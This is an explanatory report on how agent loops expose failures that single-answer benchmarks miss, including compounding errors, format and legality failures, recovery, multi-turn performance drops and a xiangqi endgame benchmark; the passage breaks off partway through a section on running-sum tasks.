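# Why single-answer benchmarks miss failures that appear when language models act in repeated, time-limited loops

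## What does an agent loop test that a single-answer benchmark does not?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For years, most benchmarks asked the model a question, and a program checked its single answer against a key. Many people now use the same models as agents, which act step by step. An agent might run a command on a computer, read the output and run another, or it might play thirty moves against an opponent. A single-answer score is only indirect evidence of how well a model will do this work, because an agent can fail in several ways that a single-answer test can't show, such as running out of moves or getting stuck because of its own earlier actions.

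### One question, one reply

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions. The model answers each question once, and each answer gets its own mark. Suppose one question describes a game in which two players each spread up to 20 troops over three battlefields, A, B and C. Whoever puts more troops on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. The opponent has put 10 on A, 10 on B and none on C. Which placement beats that: (a) 7, 7 and 6, (b) 11, 0 and 9, or (c) 5, 5 and 10?

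The testing program sends the model this text as a prompt. The model writes a reply, perhaps with some working, and ends with a letter. The program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key, which gives (b) because 11 troops beat 10 on A and 9 beat 0 on C. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The next question may be on an unrelated subject, such as contract law, and nothing carries over from the troop question. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a test as having a prompt, a response and grading logic.

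### Three turns of a game

An agent loop is a cycle in which a model receives an observation, replies with an action, and sees the result before it acts again. The troop game becomes an agent loop when the model has to play it. The game, usually called Colonel Blotto, is one of four in *MINDGAMES* (2026), a platform on which language-model agents compete. In each round, both players commit their troops in secret and must write their placements in a fixed format inside square brackets. The hypothetical game below follows those rules, with five rounds and 20 troops a round.

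On the first turn, the program that runs the game sends the model an observation: round 1 of 5, no score yet, 20 troops to place, and a reminder of the format. The model writes a paragraph about spreading its forces and ends with A7 B7 C6 in brackets. The program parses the reply by searching it for text in the right format, and finds the bracketed string. It then checks whether the move is legal, which it is because the numbers add up to 20. The opponent has placed 10, 10 and 0, so it wins A and B, and therefore the round. The program updates the state, which is its record of the game, to round 2 with the opponent one round ahead.

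The second observation therefore shows that the model is behind and lists the troops both sides placed. The model replies with A11 B0 C9, which parses, adds up to 20, and beats the opponent, who has repeated the first placement. Each side has now won one round.

On the third turn the model adds one troop to B and sends A11 B1 C9. The format is valid, but the troops add up to 21, so the move fails the legality check and no troops reach the field. The next observation depends on how the designers chose to handle illegal moves. The program may ask again, substitute a default move or declare the game lost. So a model that answers the exam question correctly, and that played the winning placement one turn earlier, can still lose the game because of an addition error.

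Other loops follow much the same order. In *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, the program captures the screen, queries the model, parses the reply into an action, executes it, saves a snapshot of the game's state, and checks whether to stop.

### The vocabulary, and one word to watch

The harness is the program that connects the model to the task, reads its replies, carries out its actions and enforces the limits. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code connecting model and game. The harness in that paper also computes geometry and timing features for the model and lists the legal actions. This is a lot of help, and another harness might offer less. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which lets the model act, and points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model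 and harness together. This report uses "harness" for both unless the difference matters.

A turn is one pass through the loop, from observation to action. The full record of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory. Papers count turns differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which concerns agents that talk to a simulated customer, a turn lasts until the agent sends a message and may include several uses of software tools. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, a turn starts with a user's message or a notification and ends when the agent answers the user, so it can include many passes through the loop.

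Loops also need a limit on how long they run. A turn budget limits the number of turns, while a time or token budget limits seconds or generated text. Some testers choose a round number for the limit, and others base it on the task. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025), which uses a simulated kitchen, allows 1.5 times the smallest number of steps that could finish the dish, so a sandwich that needs at least ten steps gets fifteen.

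A synchronous loop starts the next round only after every active player has acted. Colonel Blotto works this way, as do the traditional programming interfaces that *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes and departs from. In those interfaces, fast agents sit idle until the slow ones finish.

Other papers use "synchronous" in several senses. Froger and colleagues call an environment synchronous when it changes only if the agent acts, as do Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. For a single player, that is nearly the same as the definition above. *Time to Talk* (2025), on the party game Mafia, uses "synchronous" for speakers who alternate and "asynchronous" for a group chat in which the agent decides when to speak. A survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), almost reverses this, calling live conversation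 synchronous and email asynchronous. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a task asynchronous when it has waiting time to fill, such as cutting lettuce while the patty cooks, although the model still acts once and then receives the next state. The sections below keep to the meaning about rounds. They use separate terms for whether the world stands still while the model writes its reply: "paused clock" if it does and "live clock" if it doesn't.

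### Who chooses the situations?

A few symbols make the contrast exact. In a static benchmark the tester writes questions q₁ to qₙ. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model's reply to qᵢ is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

static score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Every model faces the same list, and no reply alters any question.

For a loop, let sₜ be the state at turn t, which is everything the harness keeps track of, including what the model cannot see. The model receives an observation oₜ, often only a part of sₜ. The rules permit a set of actions A(sₜ). The model picks an action aₜ in the light of what it has seen and done so far, and a transition rule F produces the next state:

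sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

F also depends on dice rolls or opponents' moves when the task has them. The formal model in *MINDGAMES* has the same parts, plus a function that determines which players must act in each state.

The tester writes the starting state s₁, the rules and the scoring, and the later states arise during play. Even in the toy game, if both sides always place all 20 troops, each has 231 placements to choose from, so one round can go 53,361 ways and three rounds about 150 trillion ways. The model's own play partly determines which of these it meets, so a loop score, which is an average over runs, is also an average over states that the model helped to produce.

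Machine-learning researchers knew of this problem well before language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn to copy an expert, such as one steering a car in a racing game. Each turn of the wheel changes the next view of the road, which violates the usual statistical assumption that test cases arrive independently from one fixed source. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) write that the learner's predictions "influence the input-distribution it is tested on".

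If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert would meet, it will make Nε mistakes on average over N independent questions of that kind. Ross and colleagues show that when the learner drives, the expected number can reach the order of N²ε, because an early mistake may lead to stretches of road that the expert never visited and the learner never studied. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is 0.2 mistakes on the independent questions and a ceiling of 4 when driving. The ceiling is a worst case, not a forecast for language models, which do not learn from a single expert's drives. The expected number also grows only in proportion to N if the error rate is measured in the learner's own situations and the expert could get back on track from them within a few steps. The warning that still applies to language models is that the error rate depends on where it is measured,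 and a static benchmark measures it on situations the tester chose.

An agent loop is closer to real work than a single-answer benchmark, but it is worse at isolating any one skill. When every model answers the same questions, a gap in scores cannot come from one model having met harder ones. In a loop it can, because a model's earlier actions affect what it faces later. In a game, a model that blunders early may never reach the difficult endgame, and a model that plays well will face positions its rivals never saw.

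Because observations are usually partial, the model may also have to act to get information. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 46 short, puzzling stories, each with a hidden explanation. None of the models solved any from the story alone. When they had up to 20 turns and could ask yes-or-no questions of a judge (another language model that had the answer), the best model, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4%. The six models are small or older by the standard of late 2026, but the zero probably has more to do with the puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles whose opening story does not contain enough information to solve them, so a single-answer version of this task would measure very little.

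Other tasks can be converted to a single-answer format, but they lose the feedback that follows an action. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see through a user's camera, includes a static version of its own 120 tasks. This version keeps the goals and scenes but gives the model a fixed sequence of images, so the model never sees the result of an action or hears back from the user. One converted item shows a cleanup guide, some broken glass and the nearby tools, presumably to ask what to do with them. The model can still reason about the glass, but it can't pick up the wrong tool and then have to deal with the mistake. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, classifies a test as interactive if the model's actions influence later states, observations or rewards beyond a single test item.

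### Four things the loop adds

*Multi²* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, excludes mathematics and coding benchmarks from its experiments because most of them check one final output. These benchmarks do little to test how a model handles forbidden actions, accumulating errors or half-finished work. An agent loop tests all three, as well as how the model handles a time limit, and each of these four differences has an everyday example.

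In an agent loop, later turns depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent tidying a folder renames a file from "draft" to "final", then tries to open "draft" ten commands later. That command would have been correct at the start of the run, but the agent's own rename made it wrong.

The model's reply has to fit a format. In the poker game that Yue and colleagues use, the harness accepts fold, check, call, raise and all-in. A poker player can call by saying "I'll see your bet", but a strict harness can't process that reply. Static tests also need a format, since a program has to find the letter in the reply, but a misread answer there loses one mark and doesn't change the next question. In a loop, the game continues from the state that the misreading produced.

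An agent loop also tests how well a model uses a limited number of turns. In the puzzle task above, every question and every attempted answer uses up a turn. A model that learns a lot from 20 sensible questions but never attempts an answer gets the same score as if its questions had been irrelevant.

Finally, an agent loop tests recovery, which is the ability to return, after a mistake, to a state from which the task can still be completed. In a kitchen game, for example, a cook who puts the top of the bun on before the patty can't simply follow the next line of the recipe. The cook has to notice the mistake, take the bun off and then carry on. An examiner could write a question about a misplaced bun, but the mistake would be the examiner's, and the model would know from the prompt that something was wrong. These difficulties also make one another worse, because a reply that the harness rejects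 may use up a turn, and each lost turn leaves fewer for repairs.

### From question sets to loops

Single-answer benchmarks include MMLU (2020), which asks multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval (2021), which asks for short pieces of code and runs them to see whether they work. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, credits both with being standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models. These qualities are useful because new models appear every few weeks.

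Researchers had long used text adventure games to evaluate language agents, though these games tended to accept only a closed list of commands. By 2022 there were also simulated households and a simulated web shop. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then combined eight environments, including an operating system, a database, a card game and a shopping site, and tested 27 language models in them. A typical problem took between 5 and 35 turns, depending on the environment. The test set has 1,091 problems and needs around 13,000 model calls, which the researchers estimate is about as many as MMLU needs. The same number of calls would cover roughly twelve times as many problems if each took one call. The researchers also classified runs by how they ended, with separate categories for outcomes such as an invalid action or an exhausted turn limit, which right-or-wrong scoring does not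 record.

Loops have since become common, but most evaluations still use a fixed set of tasks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update an evaluation. Interactive designs rose from 9.5% of them in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026, while the share with a fixed collection of tasks or starting points stayed near 95%. A language model assigned these labels and nobody checked the design labels by hand, so the percentages are not reliable to the decimal, but labelling error is unlikely to explain a threefold rise. About nine in ten of the interactive papers from 2026 also have a fixed collection. Wang gives the example of a benchmark with 50 set web-development tasks, in which the agent works on each task in a loop, revising its work after feedback from a browser.

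A benchmark can therefore test an agent loop, and two of the best-known coding benchmarks do so in practice. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported fault in a real piece of software, and the agent passes if the software's tests pass after its changes. Terminal-Bench sets jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source. The term "static" is also used loosely. Froger and colleagues call the original SWE-bench "static" because it scores only the final result, even though an agent may take dozens of turns to get there.

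The same problems can serve as a single-answer test or an agent loop, depending on the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that converts benchmarks to a common harness, has a category for tests, mostly of coding, that originally allowed one reply per problem and whose results change measurably when the model can run its code in a terminal and try again.

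## How far do scores fall when the same task is spread over several turns?

One way to measure the effect of the loop is to give models the same task in a single turn and over several turns, then compare the scores. Two experiments come close to this. In one, 12 models played Chinese-chess endgames that they could have won by force, and the researchers also recorded whether each model found the right first move. In the other, researchers took questions that models usually answer correctly and split each one across several messages. Scores fell steeply in both, although the extra turns were not the only cause.

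### Endgames that a perfect player would win

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, a benchmark of 119 Chinese chess (xiangqi) problems from classical collections. The model plays Red, which can force checkmate in every problem, as the researchers confirmed with a search program and then by hand. Pikafish, a strong xiangqi engine, plays Black.

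The forced wins take between 3 and 11 plies (moves by one side), with a median of 9, which means five good moves by Red. The harness stops a game after 40 plies, so a model has plenty of time to win by a longer route. In the main setting, the harness shows the model the whole board and every legal move on each turn. The model can also test a line of play on a copy of the board before moving, but it has to supply Black's replies itself. Each model played each position three times in this setting and three times in a second setting that mostly hid the board, for a total of 8,568 trajectories.

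With the board shown, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games, followed by GPT-5.5 (9.0%), Qwen 3.7 Max (6.2%), Claude Opus 4.7 (5.3%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.8%). The other seven models each won less than 1%. All 12 are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

The researchers then compared each model's first move with a reference move, the one the search program preferred. Models played the reference move in 26.1% of trials and won only 13.9% of those trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro played it in 45.1% of its trials and won 22.1%, while GPT-5.5 played it in 42.9% and won 9.0%. A test of first moves would have given these two models similar scores, although Gemini won more than twice as many games.

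The models also won less often when the forced win was longer. Averaged over the 12 models, the win rate was 11.1% when the forced win took 5 plies, 6.1% for 7, 2.9% for 9 and 1.8% for 11. This fits the idea that each extra move is another chance to make a mistake, though the longer problems may also be harder from the first move.

Models that failed seldom ran out of turns. The 40-ply cap ended only 29 of the 4,284 games with the board shown. In about three quarters of the failures, Black won on the board, and in most of the rest the model resigned. One wasted move can lose the game, because in 106 of the 119 positions Black also has a forced mate if it gets a free move.

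### One position, three models

Position SQYQ-251 shows how a good first move can fail to lead to checkmate. Columns run from a to i and rows from 0 to 9, with Red at the bottom. Red must checkmate Black's general, which is on e7.

Red's horse jumps from h4 to g6 and gives check, and the general has to step sideways to f7. Red then sacrifices a rook by moving it from b8 to f8, next to the general, and Black's horse on h9 has to capture it. This capture makes the mate possible because a cannon in xiangqi captures by jumping over exactly one piece, and Black's horse is now where Red needs that piece. Red moves a cannon from i9 to f9, where it attacks the general over Black's horse. The general can't go back to e7 because Red's horse covers that square.

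Qwen 3.7 Max worked out all five plies before its first move, tested them on the copy of the board and then played them. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the same first move and waited for Black's reply. It then tested the remaining three plies and won the same way.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also began with the horse, and the general moved to f7 as before. DeepSeek then moved its rook to e8 and wrote that this was check. It would have been check one turn earlier, when the general was on e7, but now the rook threatened nothing, and Black used the free move to checkmate Red. All three models would have received full marks on a test that scored only the first move.

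### Rehearsal, forfeits and repeated wins

The copy of the board was of limited use because the lines models tested on it often included illegal moves or replies that Black didn't play. The harness accepted 6,749 requests to test a line, and 32.3% of these stopped at an illegal move. Of the one-ply tests, 96.3% were legal, but only 37.4% of the lines of five to eight plies were legal throughout. In 1,677 cases, a model tested a fully legal line and then played its first move in the game. Black's reply differed from the one the model had assumed in 49.3% of these cases. The assumed replies weren't necessarily bad, since Black may have had several equally good ones.

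Rehearsal still seems to help the strongest models. Chai and colleagues took positions that GPT-5.5 had already won at least once and replayed them with and without the tool. GPT-5.5's win rate was 39.7% with the tool and 25.4% without it. Gemini's win rate fell by a similar amount without the tool, from 48.3% to 33.3%, but with only 20 positions that difference could be chance.

A model forfeits the game if it keeps sending illegal moves or sends no command. With the board shown, forfeits ended 2.7% of trials on average. Qwen 3.7 Max forfeited 25.5% of its trials, mostly because its replies contained no command, but it still had the third-highest win rate. Its score therefore reflects both its skill at xiangqi and its failures to operate the harness. With the board mostly hidden, the average forfeit rate rose to 27.6%, and Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited 93.8% of their trials.

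The models also usually failed to win all three games on positions they had won at least once. Gemini won at least one of its three games on 38.7% of the positions (its pass@3) but all three on only 5.9% (its pass^3). For GPT-5.5 the figures were 17.6% and 2.5%. Gemini's wins were concentrated on 46 positions, where it won only 57% of its games.

### What the first move can and can't stand in for

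Gemini's 45.1% comes from first moves that the researchers recorded inside the loop, with the loop's prompt and tools. They did not give the models the positions as separate puzzles, so the gap between 45.1% and 22.1% does not compare a puzzle test with the same puzzles in a loop. A model asked for only one move might have done better or worse.

The first move is also a lenient measure. Gemini opened with a check in 95.5% of its trials. In these positions, a random legal move gives check about 10.7% of the time and matches the reference move 3.3% of the time. If nearly all the reference moves are checks, a player who picked a check at random would match the reference roughly three times in ten, slightly above the 12 models' combined rate of 26.1%. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did clearly better than that, but some of the matching first moves were probably made without a plan. The measure can also count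 a winning move as wrong, because a few positions may have more than one winning first move. That can't matter much, since models won only 0.8% of the games they began with a different move.

A puzzle that required the whole winning line would be much stricter. DeepSeek would have failed SQYQ-251 on such a test, as it did in play, so the gap between the two formats might shrink or vanish. The written puzzle could even be harder for some models. Gemini tested the second half of its win only after seeing Black's reply, which it would have had to predict in a written solution. The results therefore show that scoring only the first move overstates what these models can do, but not that a loop is harder than every static test of the same positions.

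Because of a programming error, all 57,000 of the harness's messages about check read "No", even when the model was giving check. Pikafish could not load two of the positions, so a simpler program defended them. Those two positions accounted for 39 of the 178 wins with the board shown. Without them, the average win rate drops from 4.15% to about 3.3%.

The result from the setting that hid the board needs even more caution. The model saw the board once and then had to follow the game from the moves alone, and the average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. The drop may not be purely a failure of memory, because the prompt described the standard opening position instead of an endgame. Of the first-turn moves that the harness rejected, 70.5% would have been legal only at the start of an ordinary game.

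To find the cause of the apparent memory failure, the researchers ran an ablation, repeating the test while changing one part of the set-up at a time. Gemini and GPT-5.5 received the same corrected prompt in every version and played only positions that they had each won before. With the board refreshed and tools available, Gemini won 48.3% and GPT-5.5 won 39.7%. Without the refreshed board or tools, they won 41.7% and 38.1%. In the original hidden-board setting, they had won 20.0% and 9.5% on the same positions. Most of the apparent memory failure in these two models therefore came from the prompt and the feedback.

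### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025) controlled the comparison much better in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 600 instructions from existing single-answer benchmarks and split each one into small pieces called shards. In one of the originals, a school maths problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60.

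In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed them, editing where necessary. The instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing documents.

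Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. On each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. The model under test can reply in any way and isn't told that more information is coming. Whenever it gives a full answer, the program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or when the pieces run out.

This loop is more forgiving than an endgame because the model's replies can affect the order and wording of what the user says next, but they can't change the problem or make it unsolvable. The model still carries forward the transcript, including everything it has written.

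The experiment has five conditions. The scores below are averages, in percent, over the four tasks that have a right or wrong answer.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | At most one new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
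| RECAP | SHARDED, then a last message that restates every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece per turn, with all the earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

CONCAT controls for rewording. If splitting the task had lost information, the CONCAT score would have fallen too, but it hardly did. The large drop occurs only when the pieces arrive in separate messages.

Restating the pieces recovered only part of the lost performance. For GPT-4o, RECAP recovered about half of the drop between FULL and SHARDED, and SNOWBALL recovered about a fifth. For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP recovered 44% and SNOWBALL 31%. RECAP is also hard to use in practice because it requires knowing in advance which message will be the last.

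In RECAP, the last message contains everything in the CONCAT prompt. The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) adds that this message also tells the model its earlier answers were wrong. Even so, GPT-4o solved only about 43% of the problems it had failed in SHARDED form. Judging by its CONCAT score, it would have solved at least three quarters of them in a new conversation. Having the earlier conversation in its context must have made the problems harder.

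### How large was the loss, and what kind of loss was it?

All 15 models in the main experiment, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse in SHARDED conversations than in a single turn. Laban and colleagues describe a fall from about 90% to 65%. If all the models and tasks in their results table count equally, the averages are lower, about 66 and 40, because scores for captions and summaries are low even in a single turn. The drop is roughly 25 points either way. The researchers also report an average loss of 39%, measured relative to each model's own single-turn score.

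Scores fell far more on some tasks than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.8 to 36.3 when it wrote calls to software tools, but only from 97.4 to 68.1 when it wrote Python.

Each model tried every instruction ten times in each condition, which let the researchers measure two parts of the loss separately. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or roughly between the best and worst runs. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

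The aptitude and unreliability measures give odd results on pass-or-fail tasks. A model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten scores 100 on both, so a fall from ten successes to six would count entirely as lost reliability. The best interpretation of the finding is that the models could still solve most problems, but only some of the time.

When researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight messages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two. Telling the models in the system prompt that the instruction would arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%. Removing most of the randomness from their replies did not solve the problem either.

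In one extra task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they had the whole text. Each new piece added sentences to translate but didn't change the earlier ones, whereas a new fact about Jay's snowballs can change the whole answer. Laban and Hayashi suspect that this difference matters more than the number of turns.

The simulated conversations are also harder than real ones in one way, since few people reveal a request one small fact at a time, and easier in another, since the simulated user never changes the request and always supplies everything the model needs. The scoring favors the multi-turn version too, because the model gets credit for its best answer on any turn but has only one try in the single-turn version.

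### Do newer models lose as much?

The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, but the models it tested are now old and its scores are out of date. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

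*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another replication from the same month, found large losses on the four pass-or-fail tasks. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The two models differed most on Python, where DeepSeek kept 78.4% and GPT-5.2 kept only 39.4%.

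Liu and colleagues also object that the original experiment revealed the pieces in a random order, which could make a conversation incoherent, so they put the pieces in a logical order. The conference version of the original paper, however, says that the simulated user chose each piece to suit the conversation. Whichever description is right, random order can't explain most of the drop in scores, because GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score with the pieces in order.

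Their larger objection is that scores fall because the models misread what the user wants, not because they lose the ability to solve the problems. They argue that bigger models won't fix this because the user has left information out. To test the idea, they had a second model, a "mediator", read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request. The mediator followed a short list of rules that another model had drawn from a few failed conversations. With this help, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%.

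The result supports part of the argument, since the models can solve many more of these problems once the mediator has put the request together for them. It also counts against the claim that information is missing, because the mediator worked from the same conversation, and the user has supplied every piece by the last turn. Working out a request from scattered messages is a skill, and these results suggest that models can be good or bad at it.

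### A smaller effect on factual questions

The loss is much smaller on some other tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same method to 750 questions that require linking several facts. A user might ask when a film came out but identify it only by clues about its director. Handa and Azad tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

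Without access to documents, the models lost 17% of their single-turn score on average. They lost 11.7% when a search system looked up documents using everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Some of the loss comes from the search, since a vague clue makes a poor query.

The answers here are short facts, while most of the original tasks require the model to build something, such as a program. Laban and Hayashi had predicted that scores would fall more on tasks that involve building something. The studies also use different models and scoring, so the comparison can't prove that the type of task explains the gap. It does show that the 39% drop doesn't apply to all tasks spread over several turns.

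### How much do the model's own replies matter?

Two later studies tested whether the model's earlier replies cause the loss. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran all six tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models. The loss varied widely between tasks and models, and a high single-turn score did not predict a small loss.

The researchers then took the finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller, balanced set, the gain was about 0.07. It stayed the same when they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply, so the content of the replies affects scores apart from their length.

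A small average effect can hide large effects in particular conversations. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-turn version and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one such change improved the result. But they tried about six changes per conversation, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found a much larger effect on 48 of the split maths problems. Each model saw the same user messages either with or without its own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 89.6% of the problems without its earlier replies and 68.8% with them. Mistral-7B solved 35.4% without them and 6.3% with them, often failing because it was still asking for more information after the last piece had arrived. Llama-4 Scout's score fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, but that difference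 could be chance. All three models are old, and maths is only one of the six tasks, so these results don't contradict the small average effect that Li and colleagues found.

Şenol also inspected the 103 maths problems before the test and set aside 17, either because they duplicated problems from earlier work or because splitting seemed to have changed their meaning. Problems with a changed meaning would exaggerate the drop in scores over several turns, but they can't explain much of it, because most models scored nearly as well on the maths problems in CONCAT form as in FULL.

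Accuracy can fall much further in longer conversations. In a second experiment, Şenol had three older models keep track of things like budgets and warehouse stock for 100 turns, with questions of constant difficulty. When the whole conversation stayed in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When the program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary both removed the old replies and supplied correct figures, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

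Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-turn answers largely closed the gap on split instructions. The result held across five models, but the test has only about 100 instructions per task, which limits its precision. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), Qwen models recovered much of the loss after being trained to keep a compressed memory of the conversation. They also did better than models without this training when both received the full text at once.

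## Why do errors build up over many turns, and do models recover?

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one turn can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. How much this matters depends on what happens after the first mistake. One bad move was usually fatal in the xiangqi endgames, but an agent that opens the wrong folder can go back. Some mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. A static benchmark measures how often a model makes a mistake when it hasn't already made one, but provides very little information about what the model does afterward.

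### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose that a task has t steps and that the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself t times:

P(success) = p^t

To find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

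t = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and call the result the model's horizon length. It grows very quickly as p approaches 1:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 105 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change a static benchmark score, but under these assumptions it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. The last column shows that a horizon measured at 50% success is generous, because tasks that must succeed 90% of the time have to be less than a sixth as long.

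Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.8% per step, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

Both models are now old, but length still matters for newer ones. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds. On one task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored roughly a fifth as high when the task had 13 steps as when it was short. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in a different harness, Codex CLI. Longer tasks may also have harder steps, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the formula.

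### What changes when a model can recover

The formula assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. A toy model, made up for illustration and not taken from any study, shows what happens without that assumption. On each turn, a run is either on track or off track. A run that is on track slips with probability e, and a run that is off track recovers with probability r. Over many turns, the share of runs on track (x) settles at the level where slips and recoveries balance:

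x × e = (1 − x) × r, which gives x = r / (e + r)

If e and r are both 0.05, the run is on track for 50% of its turns over the long term. Raising r to 0.5 increases that share to 91%. If r is zero, every run eventually goes off track, and the chance of staying on track for t turns is (1 − e)^t, as in the first formula.

A static benchmark that starts every question from a clean state would give the first two models the same score, 95%, because it measures only e.

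*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a real example of a model with a low slip rate and no sign of recovery. The model, Qwen3-8B, is small and ran without a reasoning phase. It processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and had to include the number of records so far in each reply. It never miscounted in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps.

Serval then planted an error by changing the count in one of the model's earlier replies to 10 above the correct number. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about twenty steps later. When the program put a reminder of the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The low slip rate also did not hold when a block of irrelevant text came before each message, and the count went wrong in every run.

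The toy model also shows how the squared growth that Ross and colleagues found in imitation learning can arise. In the earlier example, with a 1% error rate over 20 steps and no recovery, an error spoils its own step and every later one. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore about 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 2, and doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples it. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the expected number drops to about 0.4 and grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

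### A sum that gets harder to keep

In the toy model the slip rate never changes. Sinha and colleagues tested whether that is true of language models, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies to those words, in that order, are 88, 57 and −7.

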